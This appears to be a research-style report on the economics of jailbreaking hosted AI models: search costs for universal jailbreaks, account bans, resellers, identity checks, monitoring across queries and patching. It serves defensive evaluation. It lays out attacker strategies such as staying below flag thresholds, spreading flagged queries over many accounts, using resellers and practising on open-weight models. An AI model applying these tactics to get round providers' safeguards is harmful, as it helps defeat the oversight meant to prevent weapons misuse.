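Screening makes the search roughly 5 to 11 times cheaper. The method of calculation changes the price by about as much. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, compared with $206 in the table. The lower figure is a simple average over every jailbreak found, including near duplicates. The announcement also describes the $58 jailbreak as working in every domain, but the technical report requires a jailbreak to work in only one domain, and no candidate was universal on Grok in biology.

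*AI Security Leaderboard* gives a minimum cost of $14,200 for every combination of model and domain without a success. This is a minimum because, if 1,000 random candidates all fail, the true success rate is probably below about three in 1,000, so an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average. However, the paper lists the same $14,200 for both attackers, although the screening attacker should pay much less under the formula. The claim that prices vary more than a hundredfold depends on this figure. It is safer to conclude that random search found nothing on two of the models than to treat $14,200 as their price.

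The dollar amounts also depend on the researchers' settings. For Gemini, the median cost across the five domains was $285 with three screening tests per candidate, $393 with eight and $979 with 30. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single price.

The automatic judge probably made the prices too high. In a sample that people also labeled, it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the other answers as jailbreaks. At that miss rate, a candidate that really worked on 90% of requests would score 69%, too low to count as universal.

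### What the price leaves out

*AI Security Leaderboard* assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone starting from nothing would have to collect the techniques, adapt them because providers tend to block exact copies of well-known prompts, and write the software that combines and tests them. The paper presents its prices as a way to compare models, not as estimates of what an attacker would pay.

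Skilled labor can replace most of the queries. One experienced member of the team chose 500 combinations by hand, without tailoring them to any model, and 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. An attacker trying these in random order would need about 1.3 candidates on average to find a universal one for Grok and 2.2 for Gemini, compared with about 16 and 56 for random search. These figures exclude the expert's time. At an assumed $100 an hour, three hours of work would cost more than the $278 per jailbreak that random search cost on Gemini.

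The candidates were also fixed in advance, so the estimate leaves out attacks that are adjusted based on the target's answers. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave explains in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the researchers deliberately did not run the hardest possible test. Other attackers have succeeded where the fixed candidates failed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has since got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

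The formula's most important omission is probably account bans. It prices a query by its tokens alone, which assumes that an attacker can send hundreds of requests about weapons without losing the account. If the provider in the 1,750-query example flagged every query and closed each account after 20, the attacker would use up 88 accounts. Replacing them would cost as much as the queries at 20 cents per account, and 50 times as much at $10.

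### Spreading one search over many requests

Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, each further answer takes little more than one query. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares it to a recipe that keeps producing harmful and accurate information, which matters for a harmful project that takes many exchanges with the model. The cost of finding the jailbreak is spread over all those exchanges.

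Suppose it costs *S* to find the universal jailbreak and *u* to get each answer with it, while a separate search for each answer costs *r*. For *n* answers, the universal jailbreak costs *S* + *nu* and the separate searches cost *nr*. The universal jailbreak is cheaper when

*n* > *S* / (*r* − *u*)

At 1.2 cents per query, a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests costs 1.6 cents per answer. The table shows how many answers an attacker needs before the universal jailbreak becomes cheaper. It combines the search costs from the leaderboard with the Opus price per query, so it illustrates the calculation rather than describing any one model.

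| Separate search per answer | *S* = $58 | *S* = $278 | *S* = $14,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts, $0.24 | 259 | 1,242 | 63,393 |
| 100 attempts, $1.20 | 49 | 235 | 11,994 |
| 1,000 attempts, $12 | 5 | 24 | 1,185 |
| 10,000 attempts, $120 | 1 | 3 | 119 |

A universal jailbreak is worth looking for when an attacker has many questions or when the model takes thousands of attempts per question. Someone who wants a few answers from a weakly defended model has no reason to look for one. If flagged queries get accounts banned, a universal jailbreak becomes more attractive, because the attacker goes through most of the failed attempts only once.

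Sharing a jailbreak spreads the cost further. If 100 people each use a jailbreak that cost $278 to find for 50 requests, the search costs 5.6 cents per request. A $14,200 search shared by 1,000 people costs $14.20 per person. Only the person who runs the search has to risk accounts to find the jailbreak, although the others may still lose theirs by using it.

But the provider is more likely to notice a jailbreak that many people use. If it blocks the $278 jailbreak after 100 requests, the search has cost $2.78 per request, 50 times as much as in the first example. Spammers faced the same problem when a retrained filter made their lists of good words useless. The underlying technique may still work after the exact wording is blocked, which is why the FAR.AI researchers rewrote public jailbreaks. Rewriting a known jailbreak reduces the cost of the next search but does not eliminate it.

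### Practicing on another model

An attacker can also run the search on a different system and send the target only the result. The operators of Cutwail did this when they adjusted spam using their own copies of SpamAssassin. Chen and colleagues call the equivalent for image classifiers a zero-query attack. The attacker trains a substitute network for the same task, uses its weights to work out how to alter a picture, and submits the altered version to the target. This often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes, even when they were trained on different pictures.

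A provider that looks for suspicious sequences of queries cannot detect this search, because it doesn't run on the provider's system. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on pictures that fool other networks. This makes attacks developed on other networks less likely to work.

An attacker targeting a language model can practice on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. They then face no rate limits or bans and can use methods that need the weights, such as GCG. The search still takes computing power, and the FAR.AI researchers left out methods of this kind partly because running them on every candidate and request would have taken too much computing power.

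The number of queries an attacker saves by practicing on another model depends on how often jailbreaks transfer, meaning that those developed on that model also work on the target. If each jailbreak has an independent one-in-ten chance of transferring, the attacker needs ten queries to the target on average. If the chance is only one in 1,000, practicing may save no queries compared with sending random variants directly to the target.

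*AI Security Leaderboard* gives some recent evidence on this, because it tested the same candidates on all four models. Including the expert's choices, 448 were universal on Grok and 249 on Gemini, but none was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who had practiced on the two weaker models and tried the successes on the stronger ones would have found no universal jailbreak. Some candidates may still have worked on individual requests, since a candidate could miss the 75% threshold without always failing.

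Many jailbreaks did work on both of the weaker models. Of the expert's 500 combinations, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini, so at least 116, or half of those that worked on Gemini, were universal on both, though not necessarily in the same domain. These counts don't prove that practicing on one model helps with the other, because the expected overlap would be about 178 even if success on Grok had no bearing on success on Gemini. The results for individual techniques are clearer. Some raised the success rate on both models in all five domains, while others helped with one model or domain but not another.

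None of the four models is open-weight, so these results do not directly measure how well attacks practiced on an open-weight model transfer to a closed one. That transfer is probably at least as difficult. A company that runs its own model can screen prompts and answers with separate filters and monitor the model's reasoning, and an attacker who practices on a different, downloaded model has no copy of those defenses. The target's filters may still block a prompt that overcomes the downloaded model's training to refuse.

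An attacker can avoid the problem of transfer if an open-weight model is capable enough to provide the answer. They can run it on their own computers, where no provider counts queries, limits their rate or closes accounts, so 10,000 attempts require only computing time. They can also directly change how the model generates its answers. The FAR.AI researchers used a jailbroken version of one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write many of the harmful requests for their tests, as well as sample answers for the judge's scoring guide.

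## Account bans, identity checks and monitoring across queries

When someone attacks a hosted model, the provider can close their account. How much this slows them down depends on how many failed attempts they can make before the account is closed and how hard it is to get another account.

### When a refusal counts against the account

An attacker may lose only the query when a request is refused, because a provider does not have to penalize an account for every refused request. Anthropic tells customers in its usage policy that its safeguards may block some outputs, but that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". If the company suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, slow down or limit their access, suspend it or end it. This wording does not set a number of flags that triggers any of these steps.

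A provider has good reason to keep secret how many flags it allows before closing an account. An attacker who knew that an account closes at the 20th flag could stop at the 19th, then switch to another account or wait for the old flags to expire.

The number of accounts an attacker needs depends on what the provider counts as a flag, as well as on the limit per account. Suppose the limit is 20 flags and an attacker runs a full PAIR search of 60 prompts. The model refuses 50 of them and a separate filter blocks the other ten. If the provider counts only the filter's blocks, the search collects ten flags, half the limit for one account. If the provider also counts the model's refusals, the search collects 60 flags and uses up three accounts.

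The provider may also flag a successful query if it reviews the conversation later. By then the attacker has the answer, and a ban can only block further requests.

Because He and colleagues counted every query, flagged or not, their figures are upper limits on the number of flags each attack could trigger. The actual number may be much smaller.

### Bans at Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months, according to the half-yearly counts in its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026).

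| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | Anthropic, February 2025 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | Anthropic, August 2025 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | Anthropic, July 2026 |

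These counts don't separate people who asked for help with weapons from people who broke other rules. In August 2025, Anthropic said it banned accounts for violating its usage policy. By January 2026, it had added violations of its terms of service and its supported regions policy, so the later counts may include many customers in unsupported regions. It listed the same grounds in July, so the new wording doesn't explain the jump in early 2026.

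Child abuse material can account for very few of the bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such cases, or about one report for every 760 bans.

According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company uses its own detection systems and user reports to find violations on the services that the Act covers.

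A large number of bans is weak evidence that bans keep people out, because one person who opens a new account after every ban may be banned ten times. Only about 3.5% of the bans in early 2026 led to an appeal, as we would expect if many of the accounts were mass-produced and their owners moved on to the next one. But some customers may also have thought an appeal was pointless.

Appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans accounts by mistake. The 42,000 bans reversed on appeal are a plausible minimum. If all bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the company would have closed 1.2 million accounts by mistake. The true figure is probably well below that, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

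ITHome's *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, collects complaints from banned users. One paying developer reported losing an account in October 2026 with no explanation beyond a general reference to the usage policy. Another user reported being banned within 15 minutes of signing up, before sending any messages. These stories are unverified, but if the second is true, Anthropic must have based that ban on something other than prompts, such as sign-up details.

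### Measuring the cost of a ban with two red teams

A developer could test whether bans deter attackers by having testers attack the model and banning them whenever they get caught. However, testers who keep losing their accounts would spend less of their time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary a lot between testers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting the test in two. A safety case is a structured argument that a system keeps risk below a stated level. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm.

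This developer's filters log every request they block. A user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In the worst cases, an employee reviews the log and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also runs know-your-customer (KYC) checks, for example through Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, so that a banned user can't easily return.

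In the main evaluation, a red team (people paid to attack the system) tries to get answers to a list of harmful requests. The developer tells testers when they would have been banned, but lets them continue and adds a penalty to the hours they have spent. Testers earn more for getting more answers in less time, so they still have a reason to avoid being flagged.

A second red team estimates the penalty by timing its attempts to get new accounts past the identity checks. The testers can't lawfully use some methods open to criminals, such as stolen documents, so experts adjust the result to account for them. The developer has to repeat this evaluation only when the identity checks change, and may be able to use existing studies instead.

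Each tester's result then comes to

total hours = hours spent searching + bans × hours per new account

If an account takes an hour to replace and lasts for 20 flags, each flag adds an average of three minutes to the attack. This is the asymmetric cost formula that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, measured in time instead of dollars.

### An example in which the hours per account decide the result

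The following numbers are invented. A novice's project requires answers to 30 harmful requests, and a model without safeguards would save them 200 hours of work. One tester attacks quickly and gets all the answers in 60 hours but receives 25 bans. Another works carefully and needs 140 hours but receives five. The table gives each tester's total hours after the penalty.

| Hours per new account | Quick search | Careful search |
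|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62.5 | 140.5 |
| 1 | 85 | 145 |
| 4 | 160 | 160 |
| 8 | 260 | 180 |
| 12 | 360 | 200 |
| 40 | 1,060 | 340 |

If a new account takes six minutes to get, bans add only two and a half hours to the quick search, and the attacker saves most of the 200 hours. At eight hours per account, the quick search takes more time than it saves, but the careful search still saves 20 hours. Neither search saves time once an account takes more than 12 hours to get.

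A developer who had tested only the quick attacker would have put that point at 5.6 hours. The developer should therefore run the ban evaluation first, so that the testers know the penalty before they start and can choose an attack that suits it. If accounts later become easier to get, recalculating the old results with the lower penalty may overestimate the hours an attacker needs, because the testers might have attacked less carefully had the penalty been lower.

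Comparing hours spent with hours saved is enough when one is far larger than the other. For closer cases, Clymer and colleagues built a model of how the delay changes the risk:

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

Here *p*_pre is the chance that the project has succeeded after a given time without safeguards, and *p*_post is the same chance with them. *Q* is the number of requests a novice would make per day to a model without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the time it takes to get past the safeguards for *r* requests. In the formula, an answer is equally useful whenever the novice gets it, so safeguards only delay progress.

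For example, a novice who makes three requests a day needs 20 days to make 60 requests without safeguards. If evading safeguards adds 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. Suppose half of the people who start such a project would continue for 20 days but only a tenth for 60. The safeguards then reduce the number who reach that chance of success by 80%.

The model counts only time, so it can overstate or understate how well bans work. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little expertise and less than $30,000. If a dealer sold working accounts for $100, a novice could replace 25 of them for $2,500 and lose almost no time. The second red team therefore needs a budget and permission to buy accounts. The model also leaves out the fear of arrest, which may stop someone who is willing to spend the hours.

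### Companies and resellers that replace banned accounts

The hours per account in the example are guesses, but reports from 2026 give some evidence of how easily attackers can replace accounts. Most of this evidence concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude.

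In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Neowin's *Anthropic accuses China of 'industrial-scale' attempt to steal Claude's abilities* puts the number of accounts at about 24,000. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic claims the companies got around its location blocks.

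In September, 93.5 The Lloyd and Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reported an even larger case. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba. The exchanges came from more than 3,500 accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million a day.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors. If they are roughly right, the accounts averaged 670 exchanges each in the February case and about 43,000 in the Alibaba case. A jailbreaker could not expect accounts to last that long, because questions about weapons attract attention, whereas most distillation queries look harmless. Süddeutsche Zeitung reports, for instance, that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly fed their own customers' live conversations into Claude.

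We therefore can't tell from the campaigns how many flagged queries an account can make before it is banned, but they indicate that a determined company can get thousands of accounts. At 20 flagged queries per account, 24,000 accounts would be enough for 480,000.

OpenAI has similarly accused DeepSeek of sending queries through third-party services that disguised where they came from, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). The paper also draws on reports by Google and Anthropic to describe the defenses that providers use against distillation, including usage quotas, behavioral fingerprinting and monitoring for coordinated activity. In its framework, the number of queries an attacker can make depends on money, these defenses and the attacker's ability to get around them. The same query limit may therefore stop some attackers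 but not others.

A lone attacker does not have Alibaba's resources, but can buy access from someone who handles the accounts. Russia, where Claude is not officially available, has a market of intermediaries who constantly look for replacements for blocked accounts, according to Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026). The newspaper also reported, based on Anthropic's IPO prospectus, that customers the company later identified as breaking its rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue, or $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion, from January to September 2026.

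According to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, these violations include reselling access and using Claude from unsupported countries, so much of the money may have come from people doing ordinary work. Still, the sums suggest that many accounts run up large bills before Anthropic finds them. The company says in the prospectus that detection and investigation take time.

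A reseller also makes an attacker harder to spot. If 50 customers share an account, one person's flagged queries are mixed with the harmless queries of the other 49. When the provider bans the account, the reseller replaces it and the attacker may hardly notice. But a reseller who can work out which customer keeps getting accounts banned has a strong reason to drop that customer.

Attackers can also steal accounts, which come with payment details and a record of normal use. If the provider bans a stolen account, the victim loses it.

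Enforcement also costs the provider money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could affect its growth. According to Sostav, Anthropic still strengthened its checks on users in August and September 2026, and mass blocks of Russian accounts followed in October.

### Identity checks, linked accounts and restricted models

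An identity check can extend the six minutes in the worked example to hours or days, because most people have only one identity to show. In April 2026, Anthropic was introducing checks "for a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. The company said the checks were meant to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations.

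If a provider checks the identity of only some users, the rest don't have to hand over documents, but a banned attacker can return through any route that has no check. A check at sign-up also does nothing against a stolen account, because the real owner has already passed it. A provider could ask for identification again when an account's behavior changes, but this would also interrupt customers who have just bought a new computer or started a new project.

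A provider can also reserve its most dangerous capabilities for people it has verified. Clymer and colleagues give the example of university virologists, who would benefit from such access. This works better if verified users have a separate model that the public can't query. If they use the public model, but with looser filters, a jailbreak of the public version may still produce the forbidden answer.

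Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one, a distillation case, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Better safeguards on those models could explain this, but Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and some attackers may have found the other models good enough.

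When a provider links accounts, each ban takes the attacker longer to recover from. A provider may suspect that two accounts belong to the same person if they share a payment card or device, or have the same query pattern. Suppose the quick attacker in the worked example keeps ten accounts open at once, each of which takes an hour to get. If the provider closes all ten whenever it bans one, 25 bans use up 250 accounts, and the total rises from 85 hours to 310. That is more time than the attacker saves. The attacker could instead keep one account at a time, but each would need a new device, card and query pattern, or the provider could recognize it as soon as it appears.

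The same method could also let one wrong flag shut out a whole company, because colleagues share networks, payment cards and habits. A developer quoted by ITHome said that his team had built more than a dozen projects in Claude, and that it lost two weeks of work when its access was cut off one Monday.

A provider that isn't sure whether a flagged account belongs to an attacker can ask for identification instead of banning it. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to attackers, and its monitoring flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 attackers and about 100,000 innocent users, so if it banned every flagged account, more than nine in ten bans would fall on innocent users.

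If the company asks all of them to prove who they are, and 80% of the innocent users agree, it wrongly excludes 20,000 people instead of 100,000. But 80,000 innocent people have then given the company identity documents that it can link to everything they have typed. For someone who uses a chatbot to discuss an illness, or a political opinion in a repressive country, that could be worse than losing the account.

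### Looking for patterns across many queries

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that beat deployed classifiers while learning only one bit per query. The attack drew so many flags that the paper recommends providers monitor patterns across queries as well as judging each one. Davies reports that the researchers used accounts exempt from bans, and that repeated flags would probably have led to bans on ordinary accounts. The result therefore shows that the classifiers can be beaten, but not how many accounts an outside attacker would lose in doing so. The method of Clymer and colleagues could account for those losses by adding time for each ban the researchers would have received.

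The simplest monitoring counts the flags on each account. If the provider bans an account at 20 flags, an attacker with 500 accounts can make 5,000 flagged queries without a ban by stopping at ten on each. To catch this attacker, the provider has to compare queries from different accounts.

Blacklight matched similar image queries by comparing short fingerprints of every picture. Text is harder to match because an attacker can word the same request in many ways. Even random changes to letters defeated the simple text clean-up that Zhang and colleagues tried. A monitor could compare the meaning of requests instead, but it would also group requests from thousands of students asking about the same homework problem.

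Comparing prompts by meaning may also require the provider to keep more of what its customers write, whereas Blacklight stores only fingerprints. If employees have to judge whether a group of similar prompts is an attack or a homework assignment, they will probably have to read some of the prompts.

Monitoring across queries works best against attacks that need many queries. With a ban after 20 flags, an attacker who makes 10,000 Best-of-N attempts at one request would use up 500 accounts if the provider flagged every attempt. ReNeLLM averaged about four queries per request, so one account would be enough for about five requests even if the provider flagged every query. Someone who already has a universal jailbreak sends even fewer queries per request, and those may draw no flags if the jailbreak fools the filters.

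The provider therefore has its best chance of catching an attacker during the search for a universal jailbreak. It can lengthen that search by disclosing less. Libon and colleagues note that many providers used to return the probabilities a model gave to its words, but have since restricted them because competitors can use them to extract the model's abilities. In Kaneko and Baldwin's tests, attacks without these probabilities took about ten times as many queries, which would give a monitor more chances to notice them. Withholding the probabilities doesn't help against an attacker who practices on another company's model.

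### How many hours experts need

Skilled people may be the scarcest resource for attacking well-defended models. According to the UK AI Security Institute, more than 3,700 hours of human attacks on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check prompts and answers separately from the model, produced only one full success.

One success is too few for a reliable average. If successes arrive at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for one success in 3,700 hours runs from one in about 660 hours to one in about 146,000. The total also combines all participants' hours. The person who succeeded may have been much better than the rest, and an attacker would try to hire that person rather than an average participant.

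The novice described by Clymer and colleagues could buy 300 hours of expert work with $30,000, assuming a rate of $100 an hour. If experts find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the novice would have about an 8% chance of getting one. At one per 660 hours, the chance would be 37%.

A skilled team with enough time may be able to break any current defense. The UK AI Security Institute has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested over two years, although some safeguards now take more time and expertise to break.

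Automation moves most of the work to the start. The institute spent months developing its attack and withheld some details. A researcher at a leading company then took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. But once someone has working software, each further search takes little effort, so the time needed to develop the attack no longer protects the provider from that person or anyone they share the software with.

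### Patching a jailbreak after someone finds it

Nelson and colleagues assumed in 2010 that the filter stays the same throughout an attack. A provider that patches its safeguards breaks that assumption, and a jailbreak that worked one day may fail the next. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on jailbreaks caught by its output filter, posted online or reported by outsiders for a reward. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if their price falls to what a novice might pay.

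To extend the earlier example, suppose a universal jailbreak takes 40 hours to find and the novice needs 30 answers, three a day for ten days. If the jailbreak keeps working, the novice spends 40 hours on it. If the developer blocks each jailbreak after a day, the novice needs ten, which take 400 hours to find, twice the time the novice saves on the project.

If the patch blocks only the exact wording, and each later jailbreak is a variation on the first that takes ten hours, the total is 130 hours and the attack is worthwhile again. The novice could also ask all 30 questions on the first day. Clymer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a novice can't use more than a few answers a day, which is reasonable if each question depends on how the last step went, but not if the novice can plan the questions in advance.

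The assumption also affects how the developer tests its patches. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could work through the whole list of requests in an afternoon, before a daily update took effect. During the test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

AI providers patch weaknesses in their defenses. Anthropic says it regularly updates its classifiers in response to how people use its models, and it pays outside researchers to report weaknesses through private bounty programs. Davies describes working with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers, to find and fix a number of attacks. Both companies also added defenses against the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack before the institute published the results. The institute warned, however, that improving the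 classifiers may not be enough, because the attack software can look for new weaknesses in the improved versions.

Attackers can also automate their response to patches, so that each update to security software restarts their search for a way past it. Süddeutsche Zeitung reports that a hacking group used Claude in attacks on Ukrainian targets, and that its methods resemble those of Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russian intelligence. According to Anthropic, the group built a system that checks whether security software detects the group's malware and, if so, rewrites the code until it passes again.

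A developer who cannot patch a jailbreak can still restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer a month to do either. To test whether a month is soon enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With the example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because a novice's project takes a long time even with full help from the model. They stress that the settings are highly uncertain. A project that takes only a few days would be finished before the developer responded, and they leave such threats as an open problem.
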